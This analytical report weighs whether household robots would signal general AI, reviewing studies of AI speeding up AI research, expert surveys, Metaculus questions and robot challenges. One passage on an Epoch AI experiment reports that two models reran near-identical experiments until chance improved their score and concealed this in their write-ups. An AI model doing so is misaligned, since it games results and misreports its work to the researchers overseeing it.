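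Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which is met when progress is roughly twice as fast as before and AI research automation could plausibly explain the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted the findings of METR's assessment, which she had not worked on, as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

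Doubling overall progress probably means that research itself has sped up by more than a factor of two. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance does not directly increase. As an illustration, suppose that:

rate of progress = √(research work × computing power)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate of progress would take four times as much research work, and a tenfold increase would take 100 times as much. The true relationship is unknown, but if it is similar, a shortage of chips will limit the first route long before a shortage of robots does.

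OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI said humans were still central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

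A small randomised trial gives more direct evidence that better models speed up researchers. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single, easily scored task. It also compared two models, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

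AI has done much worse at coming up with new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique. The goal was to match the improvement from a recent technique devised by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch AI allowed for how much the model's method slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not help at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither was open about it in its write-up.

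Epoch AI then tried newer models that probably had the paper in their training data. They still fell short, which suggests that coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar weakness when they gave agents six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but made so little progress on the questions that the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and were bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working.

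These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because AI can double a company's pace by writing code and running experiments for people who choose what to try. But they do cast doubt on adequacy, since agents left to themselves might soon get stuck. Agents may not fall short for long, because Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

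None of the work in these studies required a robot. AI systems have automated this much of AI research while household robots remain unreliable, so a forecaster waiting for a robot to pass the coffee test would have missed this progress.

### Machines that mine, build and repair

Cotra's other milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, can't be reached through computer work alone. In Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as a set of AI systems, with the infrastructure they run on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

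Even just to stay switched on, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. They could run some extra copies by making their software more efficient. Beyond that, they would need more hardware, so robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. To keep growing, the AIs would eventually have to find substitutes for materials that ran short.

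The milestone also depends on whether anyone has installed the robots. If AI could run power stations but people still ran all of them, AI would not be self-sufficient. Cotra expects the delay between capability and deployment to be short because AI companies and their suppliers will race to automate.

Growth requires much less than self-sufficiency. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss both an intelligence explosion and an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that make more robots, so production no longer has to wait for the human workforce to grow. A few people could still have essential jobs in such an economy. How many essential jobs could people have before the size of the human workforce limited growth again?

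A deliberately strict model gives a rough answer. Suppose that every product needs the same mix of tasks, machines do some of them almost for free, and people do the remaining share, s. If everyone moves into the remaining tasks, then:

largest possible increase in output = 1 ÷ s

If AI did all the desk work but people still did the physical work, and physical work made up half of the total, output could only double. Over a decade, that is growth of about 7% a year, which is very fast but far below 34%. Growing 34% a year for a decade would increase output 19-fold, which would require machines to do about 95% of all work, including most physical work. The model is too pessimistic in that firms would find ways to use less of whatever people still had to do, but it also ignores the time needed to build the machines, which makes it too optimistic.

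A century of growth in a decade probably needs many robots, though not necessarily household ones. The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects specialised machines, such as robots bolted to a factory floor, to do 95% to 99% of a job while a person carries parts to them or repairs them. On the strict model, that would let output grow 20- to 100-fold. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra argues that replacing the last human workers would take general-purpose robots, because supply chains contain too many odd jobs to build a machine for each. Lee agrees that general-purpose bodies are important and calls humanoid robots "a canary in the coal mine".

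### How long physical bottlenecks could last

A common objection to the research-first route is that even if AI automated research, economic transformation would still have to wait for mines, factories and robots. Cotra doubts that physical bottlenecks, regulation or culture would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. But her estimate starts when AI has the necessary abilities, so it excludes the time AI takes to acquire physical skills. Lee expects a far longer wait. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

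They disagree partly over what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is more likely to be their AI than their hardware, in which case better AI would make existing robots useful. Lee thinks robots still have inadequate hands and break down too often. He also expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots.

That range is plausible even if production grows very quickly. Cotra believes manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, they would have made a million in about seven years, 10 million in ten, 100 million in a little over thirteen and a billion in about seventeen. To reach 100 million within ten years, production would have to double about every nine months.

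The delay therefore depends heavily on how many robots the transformation needs, and also on how long they last. If each robot lasted only a year, the number of working robots would lag the total ever made by about one doubling, or one year. If each lasted only a week, as in Lee's example of an elbow motor that grinds itself down, the delay would be six or seven years unless the robots could be repaired cheaply.

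Lee's evidence comes from earlier robots. Six years ago he saw Starship's sidewalk robots delivering lunches at a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee attributes this partly to thin profit margins, so Starship is a poor guide to chip production, where AI companies already want more chips than the factories can supply. His other example, the self-driving car company Waymo, is stronger evidence. Its software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and even with technology that works, the company still needs years to expand.

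Much of what workers in chip factories know has also never been written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her first point is stronger, but it implies that automation has to begin years before anyone can do without the workers.

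AI might also get around the shortage of robots. It could direct people through cameras and earpieces, so that unskilled workers could do skilled jobs. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, but would take tens of millions of workers. Cotra also takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI would develop tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, and skip humanoid robots.

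On balance, the reply is right that there would be a delay, but it cannot establish that the delay would last decades. Lee's own range for scaling up starts at ten years, and his experience of slow robot companies comes from a time when AI did little of the engineering. A delay would also not postpone events that happen entirely inside computers.

### Where a household robot would fall

The milestone in the table is the first robot that can reliably do varied chores in unfamiliar homes without help. Mass ownership would come later, since it also depends on what robot labour costs.

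| Event to forecast | Household robot would probably | What could change the order |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches an educated adult's cognition | Lag | Robots and general AI might both be waiting for better long-term memory |
| AI outperforms people at most paid work, counting only desk jobs | Lag | Desk work might prove harder to finish than it now looks |
| AI outperforms people at most paid work, including physical jobs | Coincide | Factories might adopt specialised robots first |
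| AI automates AI research | Lag | Research might stall for lack of original ideas |
| A century of growth takes a decade | Lead slightly or coincide | Specialised machines might do enough of the physical work |
| AI becomes self-sufficient | Lead | AI might use tiny machines instead of robots |

Even if household robots come before self-sufficient AI, it is uncertain how much warning they would give. If Lee is right about scaling up, a robot that could keep house for strangers would come at least a decade earlier. If Cotra is right, the same AI that learned to keep house could soon run mines and power stations, and the warning might be only a couple of years.

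## Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 machine learning researchers expected robots to fold laundry and assemble LEGO sets decades before AI could do publishable mathematics. By December 2026 AI was proving publishable theorems, but no robot had shown that it could do either physical task to the standard in the survey question. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran the 2016 survey, and further surveys in 2022 and 2023, with various co-authors. The surveys allow an unusually fair comparison of physical milestones with language and reasoning milestones, because people from the same field dated both at the same time and by the same method.

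### Respondents and questions

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. In 2022, Grace's team contacted a random half of the researchers publishing at the same two conferences and received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the much larger 2023 survey, which covered six venues and offered $50 to each researcher contacted. It reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies (15%).

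These response rates are normal for a large survey of experts. Checks on who replied found that in 2023, people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This was the one gap that could matter, because the strongest models are built in industry. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported it in the journal version of the article, which was published in October 2025 but includes no survey after 2023. The surveys therefore don't show how researchers reacted to the advances of 2025 and 2026.

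Grace's team asked when each milestone would become feasible. In the later rounds, they defined feasible as meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent saw only a few of the milestones, so the sample for each one is small. In 2016, 30 people estimated a date for the laundry milestone and 28 for the running milestone. By 2023, each of these two had about 250 estimates.

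Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within set numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 in the later rounds. To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

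The published median is the time by which the average of the respondents' probabilities reaches 50%, rather than the middle respondent's answer. If three researchers give a task a 90%, a 40% and a 20% chance of being feasible within ten years, the average is 50%, so the published median would be ten years, even though two of the three think it will probably take longer.

### Forecasts and outcomes

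Only three of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey required a robot. One was to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Another was to assemble any LEGO set from its pieces and instructions, using non-specialised robotic hardware. The third was for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets. None of them requires the robot to work in a stranger's home, as Hall's coffee test does.

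The table compares these with four items in language and reasoning. The forecast is 2016 plus the median wait, rounded to the nearest year.

| Milestone | Forecast from 2016 | Actual year | Signed error (years; negative = too early) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | Not yet | −4 or worse |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Not yet | −2 or worse |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | 2026 | +2 |
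| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | 2023 or earlier | +1 or more |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 or earlier | +3 or more |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2025 | +25 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2059 | 2026 | +33 |

The running item changed fastest. The winning humanoid in Beijing's E-Town half-marathon took about 2 hours 40 minutes in April 2025, a slow jogging pace. A year later, a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human record. At that pace 5 km takes about 12 minutes, while the fastest men need a little under 13. The robot did not race a champion over 5 km, which a strict reading of the question might require. But the researchers were forecasting feasibility, and a robot that can keep up a winning pace for 21 km can presumably do so for 5 km. The question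 also doesn't mention autonomy, so a remotely operated robot would count.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives two results that cover the easier language items. GPT-4 got the top mark in the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays, and solved 67% of a set of short Python problems. The essay item also required getting past plagiarism detectors, which look for copied text, but not the newer software that looks for machine-written text. The Python item is more debatable. It describes a system that receives a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, and then writes the algorithm. GPT-4 had presumably seen that algorithm many times in training, which the wording allows but the people who wrote it may not have intended.

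The Putnam is an annual contest for undergraduates, and the milestone was to do as well as its best human entrants. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best person scored 90. The problems were already public by then, so a contest held after the model's training might be a better test, but this matters little when the forecast was off by 25 years.

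For research mathematics, AI had to come up with theorems worthy of top journals and prove them "routinely and autonomously". OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). One proof isn't routine, but *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. People had posed those problems, so the evidence is better for proving theorems than for inventing them. If AI took until 2030 to invent such theorems, the forecast would still have been 29 years too late.

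The two chores are harder to judge because a task can be feasible before anyone has demonstrated it. Robots do fold clothes, but no public demonstration has established that they match a shop employee in both speed and quality. "Any LEGO set" includes sets with thousands of pieces, and no general-purpose robot has been shown to assemble whatever set it is given. Newman's account of the field in September 2026 makes it hard to believe that a top laboratory could manage either chore within a year if it tried, but doesn't rule it out.

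### The order the researchers expected

The researchers expected all three physical milestones by 2028 and both of the harder mathematical ones around the middle of the century. AI mathematicians arrived before the laundry robot, so anyone who had relied on these forecasts for early warning would have expected the two in the wrong order.

The overoptimistic forecasts concern handling objects rather than physical tasks in general, since the forecast for the running robot was slightly too cautious. This fits Goldberg's point that simulation prepares robots well for running but badly for touching things. With only three physical items, though, this pattern depends heavily on a single surprising robot.

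The researchers' forecasts for physical tasks have so far missed by fewer years than their forecasts for mathematics, although the errors for laundry and LEGO are still growing. The mathematical forecasts were also further off in proportion to their length, which is a fairer comparison because a forecast of 5.6 years can be at most 5.6 years too late. By December 2026, laundry had taken nearly twice as long as expected and LEGO about a quarter longer, while the Putnam took less than a third of the expected time and research mathematics less than a quarter.

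An earlier scoring was more favorable to the researchers. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that they had expected nine milestones by March 2023 and that ten had happened. He gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25.

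The researchers got the overall number of milestones about right but were only a little better than a coin toss at predicting which ones. In another version of the analysis, Levermore put the score at 0.19, and he acknowledged that some of his verdicts were subjective. He found that AI had moved faster than forecast in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. These errors partly cancel in a total, so a good overall result can hide a bad forecast of the order.

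### How the forecasts moved

Grace's team defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The median forecast for reaching it was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in October 2023, after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 individual tasks with those from the 2016 survey. Researchers in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 tasks and earlier dates for three. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, and the average date moved only one year earlier.

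Researchers' forecasts of when AI will be able to do laundry have moved later. Respondents in 2016 predicted 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate 2019 survey in which one group of 16 researchers gave a median 55% chance that AI would manage it within ten years, or by roughly 2029. Respondents in 2023 again thought it more likely than not within ten years. A decade after the 2016 survey, AI still had not reached this milestone.

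The journal article also gives the change in the expected wait between 2022 and 2023, for respondents who named years rather than probabilities.

- Running robot: 3.5 years shorter
- Putnam competition: 2.9 years shorter
- Simple Python: 2.5 years shorter
- History essay: 1.2 years shorter
- Laundry: 0.7 years shorter
- Publishable theorems: 0.1 years longer
- LEGO: 0.4 years longer

The two surveys were about 14 months apart, so a respondent who predicted the same date in both would have given a wait about 1.2 years shorter in the second. After accounting for this, the predicted dates for the laundry and LEGO tasks moved slightly later, while the date for the running robot moved earlier. Most of these changes could be noise, since only the one for the running robot is statistically significant. Among nearly 40 such comparisons, one or two would look significant by chance.

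The theorem item is the most revealing. After language models had improved enormously, respondents moved their forecast for human-level AI 13 years earlier, but their estimate of the wait for an AI mathematician did not change. They seem to have revised their general sense of how fast AI was progressing more than they reassessed each task. Different people answered each time, so the pattern could also reflect a change in who replied, although Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences held much the same views as the rest.

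In late 2023, researchers expected AI to produce publishable theorems in 22 years, or 2045. Scored against 2026, that forecast was 19 years too late, compared with 33 years for the forecast made seven years earlier. They expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics in 27 years, which was 24 years too late if the local smoothing conjecture counts. The survey also added a physical task, installing the electrical wiring in a new house, which they expected in 17 years, so they still thought AI would do this kind of physical work before either mathematical task.

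Researchers did change their forecasts sharply for some language tasks. In 2016 they expected an AI to write a bestselling novel by 2049. Zhang and colleagues found that by 2019 the expected date had moved to 2034, possibly because a new kind of language model had appeared in the meantime.

The method may make the later medians look more cautious than the respondents were. Grace's team kept the original tasks in the survey whether or not AI had already done them. The fitted gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so even a task AI has already done gets a future date. A later median for school essays therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers thought AI had regressed.

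### Wording and physical work

Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence), and others estimated when this would be true of every occupation (full automation of labour). In 2023 the median estimates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation, although the two ought to arrive at about the same time, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

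Grace and colleagues suggested in their preprint that respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". If so, the 69-year gap would mean that respondents expect robots to lag far behind machine thinking, and household robots would arrive far too late to be a useful signal of general AI.

Other answers in the same surveys count against this reading, because they show that respondents did not expect physical work to be automated last. Respondents who estimated a date for full automation also named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science, with 77. Healthcare, management and the arts made up the rest of the top five, which included no manual trade. In 2016 the median estimate for automating truck drivers was 10 to 13 years,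 depending on where the respondents had studied, and for AI researchers it was at least 80 years.

The order of the questions may explain more. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job that would be even harder to automate. People who have just thought about the hardest case will probably give a later date. In the journal version, Grace's team dropped the suggestion about physical work and wrote that they did not know the cause.

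Forecasts also depend heavily on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the raw replies about high-level machine intelligence. Among respondents asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years. Among those asked for probabilities, the median was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

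An effect of this size could easily account for the small errors in the table, such as +2 for the running robot or −2 for LEGO, but not for the gap between 2059 and 2026. It is also unlikely to explain the reversed order, because Grace's team used both forms of question for every milestone and combined the answers in the same way.

Individual answers also varied widely. Adamczewski pooled the task and occupation answers and found that the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. He also looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven quoted a date for human-level AI, and six of those gave only the earlier of the survey's two dates, 2047. That date is often presented as the researchers' view, but it is only one of their two answers and leaves open whether they had robots in mind.

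### Individual views on robots and general AI

Comparing medians shows which milestones researchers as a group expected first, but not whether a researcher who expects household robots soon also expects general AI soon. Grace's team has not published a test of this, although one would be possible because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the anonymised answers. About 250 people estimated when AI would achieve each task, and 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents did so for high-level machine intelligence. If questions were assigned at random, roughly 150 people would have given estimates for both laundry and high-level machine intelligence.

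A simple correlation between people's dates for laundry and for human-level AI would not be enough, because some people expect everything early. The analysis would have to test whether a person's laundry date helps predict their date for human-level AI after controlling for their dates for essays or programming. With four tasks per person and two forms of question, the usable sample would shrink quickly. Following the same people over time would also help, but the samples are tiny. In one part of the 2019 survey's panel, only three people gave a date for laundry.

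The closest available evidence, a comparison of groups, suggests that expertise in robotics made little difference to when people expected human-level AI. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked roboticists and other AI experts almost the same question that machine learning researchers had been asked in 2016. According to Grace and colleagues, the median answer was 2065 among the roboticists, 2061 among the other experts and 2057 among the machine learning researchers.

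Even a strong link between the two dates would only be evidence about how researchers think, and researchers wrongly predicted the order in which AI would master chores and mathematics. Unlike entrants in forecasting tournaments, they also had no stake in whether their answers were right.

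## Public predictions and bets about robots

Some people have publicly predicted when household robots will arrive, and a few have bet money on it. For most of the past 40 years, the dates they gave were far too early. In 2025, however, a roboticist listed chores that he thought robots would take up to a year and a half to master, and a company's robots did most of them in about three months.

### Early promises and current ones

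The forecasts from 1983 and 2005 that Bhamidipaty and colleagues list were both too early. The South Korean minister predicted a robot in every household, which has still not happened. The "real market" for personal robots that the Wall Street analyst predicted came nine years late if robot vacuum cleaners count, since the Roomba went on sale in 2002. If the robots have to do a variety of chores, the forecast was off by at least 33 years. Moravec's repeated postponements of his own predictions show that expertise didn't help much.

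Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, cites the head of a humanoid company who expects humanoids to be in 10% of US households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. If manufacturers built 10,000 humanoids in 2026, a figure within Cotra's range, and doubled production every year, they would have made 310,000 by the end of 2030. To make 13 million by then, they would have to increase production almost sixfold every year. Brooks says no technology has ever spread that fast, including mobile phones and the internet.

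Others in the industry are more cautious. According to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, the chief executive of Boston Dynamics said in an interview that robots might enter homes in five to ten years. Brooks also quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which one founder after another played down expectations at a humanoid conference. Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer, a good idea that the technology of its day could not deliver.

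### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a table of dated predictions about robots, AI, self-driving cars and spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050. He explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022) that he was reacting to hype, which had led people to believe, among other things, that all manual labour was about to disappear. Most of his predictions give a year before which something will not happen, marked NET ("no earlier than"). Some also give a year by which it will have happened, marked BY.

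In July 2026, Brooks reviewed the predictions that were still open (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, 2026). The table combines his verdicts from that review and from January.

| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | His dates | His verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open; very slow progress |
| Robot that gets around almost any US home | Lab demo NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No lab demo yet; product dates in danger |
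| Robot that carries a package from the van to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | No plausible demo; 2028 date correct |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | Correct |
| Robot that seems as intelligent as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |

Brooks wrote "I hope!" next to the 2040 date for "Dexterous robot hands generally available". In 2018 he said that the hands in wide use had not improved in 40 years. By January 2026 he thought suction grippers had become much better at picking things out of jumbled piles, but hands with fingers had barely advanced, and "learning methods have failed to accelerate performance". He has since predicted that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

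Rodney Brooks's entry on homes describes "a robot that can navigate around just about any US home", with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. In 2018 he commented that "What is easy for humans is still very, very hard for robots", which is close to Moravec's paradox. In January 2025 he thought a lab demonstration might come within a few years, because investors had put a lot of money into home-robot companies. A year later he still had not seen a suitable robot cope with clutter and even a single step. Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum navigated impressively, but only on flat floors. In July he added that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. He has some basis for the comparison, because one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in real homes.

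Brooks's record is good, but he scores it generously. A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction fails only if the event happens before the date, so a forecaster who mostly makes NET predictions will do well whenever progress is slow. Brooks evidently also treats his dates for home robots as rough guesses about when the robots will arrive. In July he wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates were "in real danger" because nobody had given a lab demonstration, although a delay makes a prediction of "no earlier than 2030" safer. He also wrote that his 2028 date for robots that help the elderly was right and that the robots were in reality much further away.

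Rodney Brooks's robot dates, if read as guesses about arrival, were too early, but by much less than those of the people he was criticising. He gave 2025 as the earliest possible year for a demonstration of package delivery by robot, and in January 2026 he doubted there would be one this decade. He now describes his predictions overall as a little too optimistic. He had already concluded in 2023 that progress would be "even slower than I thought five years ago", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*.

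A commenter in Hacker News' *2026 Predictions Scorecard* accused Brooks of "rules lawyering," citing the home entry as an example. Brooks excludes small four-legged robots because he says their flailing legs are unsafe around children and they can't do anything useful in a home. His 2018 wording mentions neither condition. If such a robot had qualified before 2026, his prediction for the lab demonstration would have been too pessimistic. But he also points out that four-legged robots slip and can't open unfamiliar doors. A robot that can be stopped by a closed door does not meet the requirement to get around just about any home.

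Scoring the two 2028 predictions about 18 months early is riskier. Brooks did so because he had seen no real progress in at least eight of the ten years he had allowed. That is a fair argument about products, which take years to develop after the first demonstration, but it would be a poor one about demonstrations themselves, which can come suddenly. Brooks also has a stake in the outcome, since his current company, Robust AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, an alternative to humanoid robots.

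### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts and scores each forecaster's accuracy. Two of its most popular questions ask when someone will announce a general AI system, and only one involves a robot.

For the stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a single system has to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to catch it out and can send images and audio as well as text
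- score an average of at least 90% on a wide range of academic exam questions
- solve at least 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt
- assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people, when given suitable robot hardware

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set a lower standard. The system must pass an easier Turing test, work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and learn to explore the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play.

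The median forecast for the weaker question fell by about 25 years between early 2020 and 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Both forecasts have risen and fallen since then.

| When people forecast | Weaker question | Model-car question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | — | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | — | The Decoder |
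| Late 2024 | December 2026 | — | Metaculus |
| Early 2025 | — | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| Around mid-2026 | June 2028 | — | Metaculus |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Both questions were still open as of the latest figures. The forecasters were much less certain about the model car question. The middle half of their combined probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036, compared with September 2026 to November 2029 for the weaker question.

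If the weaker question resolves in 2027, the early 2020 forecast will have been about 24 years too late, an error similar to the survey researchers' on mathematics. The 2023 forecast was too early, since no system had qualified by the end of January 2026.

The gap between the two medians was five years and eight months in October 2025 and three years and two months in the latest figures. It is tempting to read this as the time forecasters think robots need to catch up, and to conclude that robots have been catching up quickly. But the questions differ in several ways besides the car. A two-hour Turing test against hostile judges is much harder than the easier version, and the stricter question also has its own exam and programming requirements. As one system has to meet every condition:

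date of the stricter milestone = the latest of the dates for the Turing test, exams, programming and model car

Suppose, with invented dates, that robots could assemble the car in 2029 and a system could pass the harder Turing test in 2030. The physical requirement would not delay the milestone, which would arrive in 2030 either way. If robots couldn't assemble the car until 2033, the requirement would delay the milestone by three years.

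The stricter question also requires a single system to pass every test. If one company's robot assembled the model car and another company's chatbot passed the Turing test, the question would remain open until somebody combined the two abilities. Somebody also has to run the tests and publish the results. AI that proves research theorems can presumably do SAT mathematics, so the weaker question probably remains open because of its Turing test, its limits on training, or a lack of interest in running the full set of tests, none of which has much to do with robots. To isolate the effect of the physical requirement, Metaculus could ask the same people to forecast the stricter question with and without the model car.

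### Gary Marcus's cook

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on whether AGI would arrive by 2029. Marcus named five things he thought AI would still be unable to do, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. He presented this as an extension of the coffee test, but it is considerably harder because a cook has to prepare many different dishes, often several at once, with whatever pans and knives are there. A purpose-built cooking machine would fail because the kitchen could be anyone's.

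AI needed to do only three of the five tasks for Marcus to lose. Besides cooking, the tasks were following a film, understanding a novel, writing long programs without bugs and translating mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. Musk could therefore have won even if no robot could cook. Marcus treated cooking as one of several signs of general intelligence, which is a weaker claim than saying that AGI requires it.

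Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed on a bet at 10:1 odds about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They drew its ten tasks from Marcus's earlier essays but left out his cooking task. The list includes writing brief biographies and Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. None of the tasks needs a robot, so the result won't show whether AI can work in a kitchen.

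One reader complained that the terms did not require AI to repeat a success, so it could get credit for a task after succeeding once by luck. The same complaint applies to the best-known case of a forecaster underestimating household robots.

### Benjie Holson's household challenges

In September 2025, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* set roboticists 15 challenges, with a bronze, a silver and a gold medal in each of five events. Benjie Holson wrote that robots could already fold towels using a neural network trained on hundreds of teleoperated recordings of that short activity. Folding towels takes little force, no sense of touch, hands that only open and close, and precision of one to three centimetres. Holson chose chores that he thought would need more.

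The table shows where each challenge stood in early 2026, when he published a second set.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: done | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: done |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: done | Turn a sock inside out: done | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: done | Make a peanut butter sandwich: done | Use a key: done in an easier form |
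| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: done | Use a dog waste bag: done | Peel an orange: done only with a tool |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter: done | Wash peanut butter off its own gripper: done | Wash a greasy pan: done |

Most of the successes came from one company, Physical Intelligence. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) appeared on 22 December, a little over three months after the challenge. The company trained its existing VLA, π0.6, further on recordings of each chore, usually less than nine hours per chore. On average, the robots completed the chore in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through it. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with 11 of the 15 challenges. The company itself counts ten, excluding the orange because the robot used a tool. IHMC Robotics completed the first door challenge in October,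 and Sunday Robotics completed the sock-rolling challenge.

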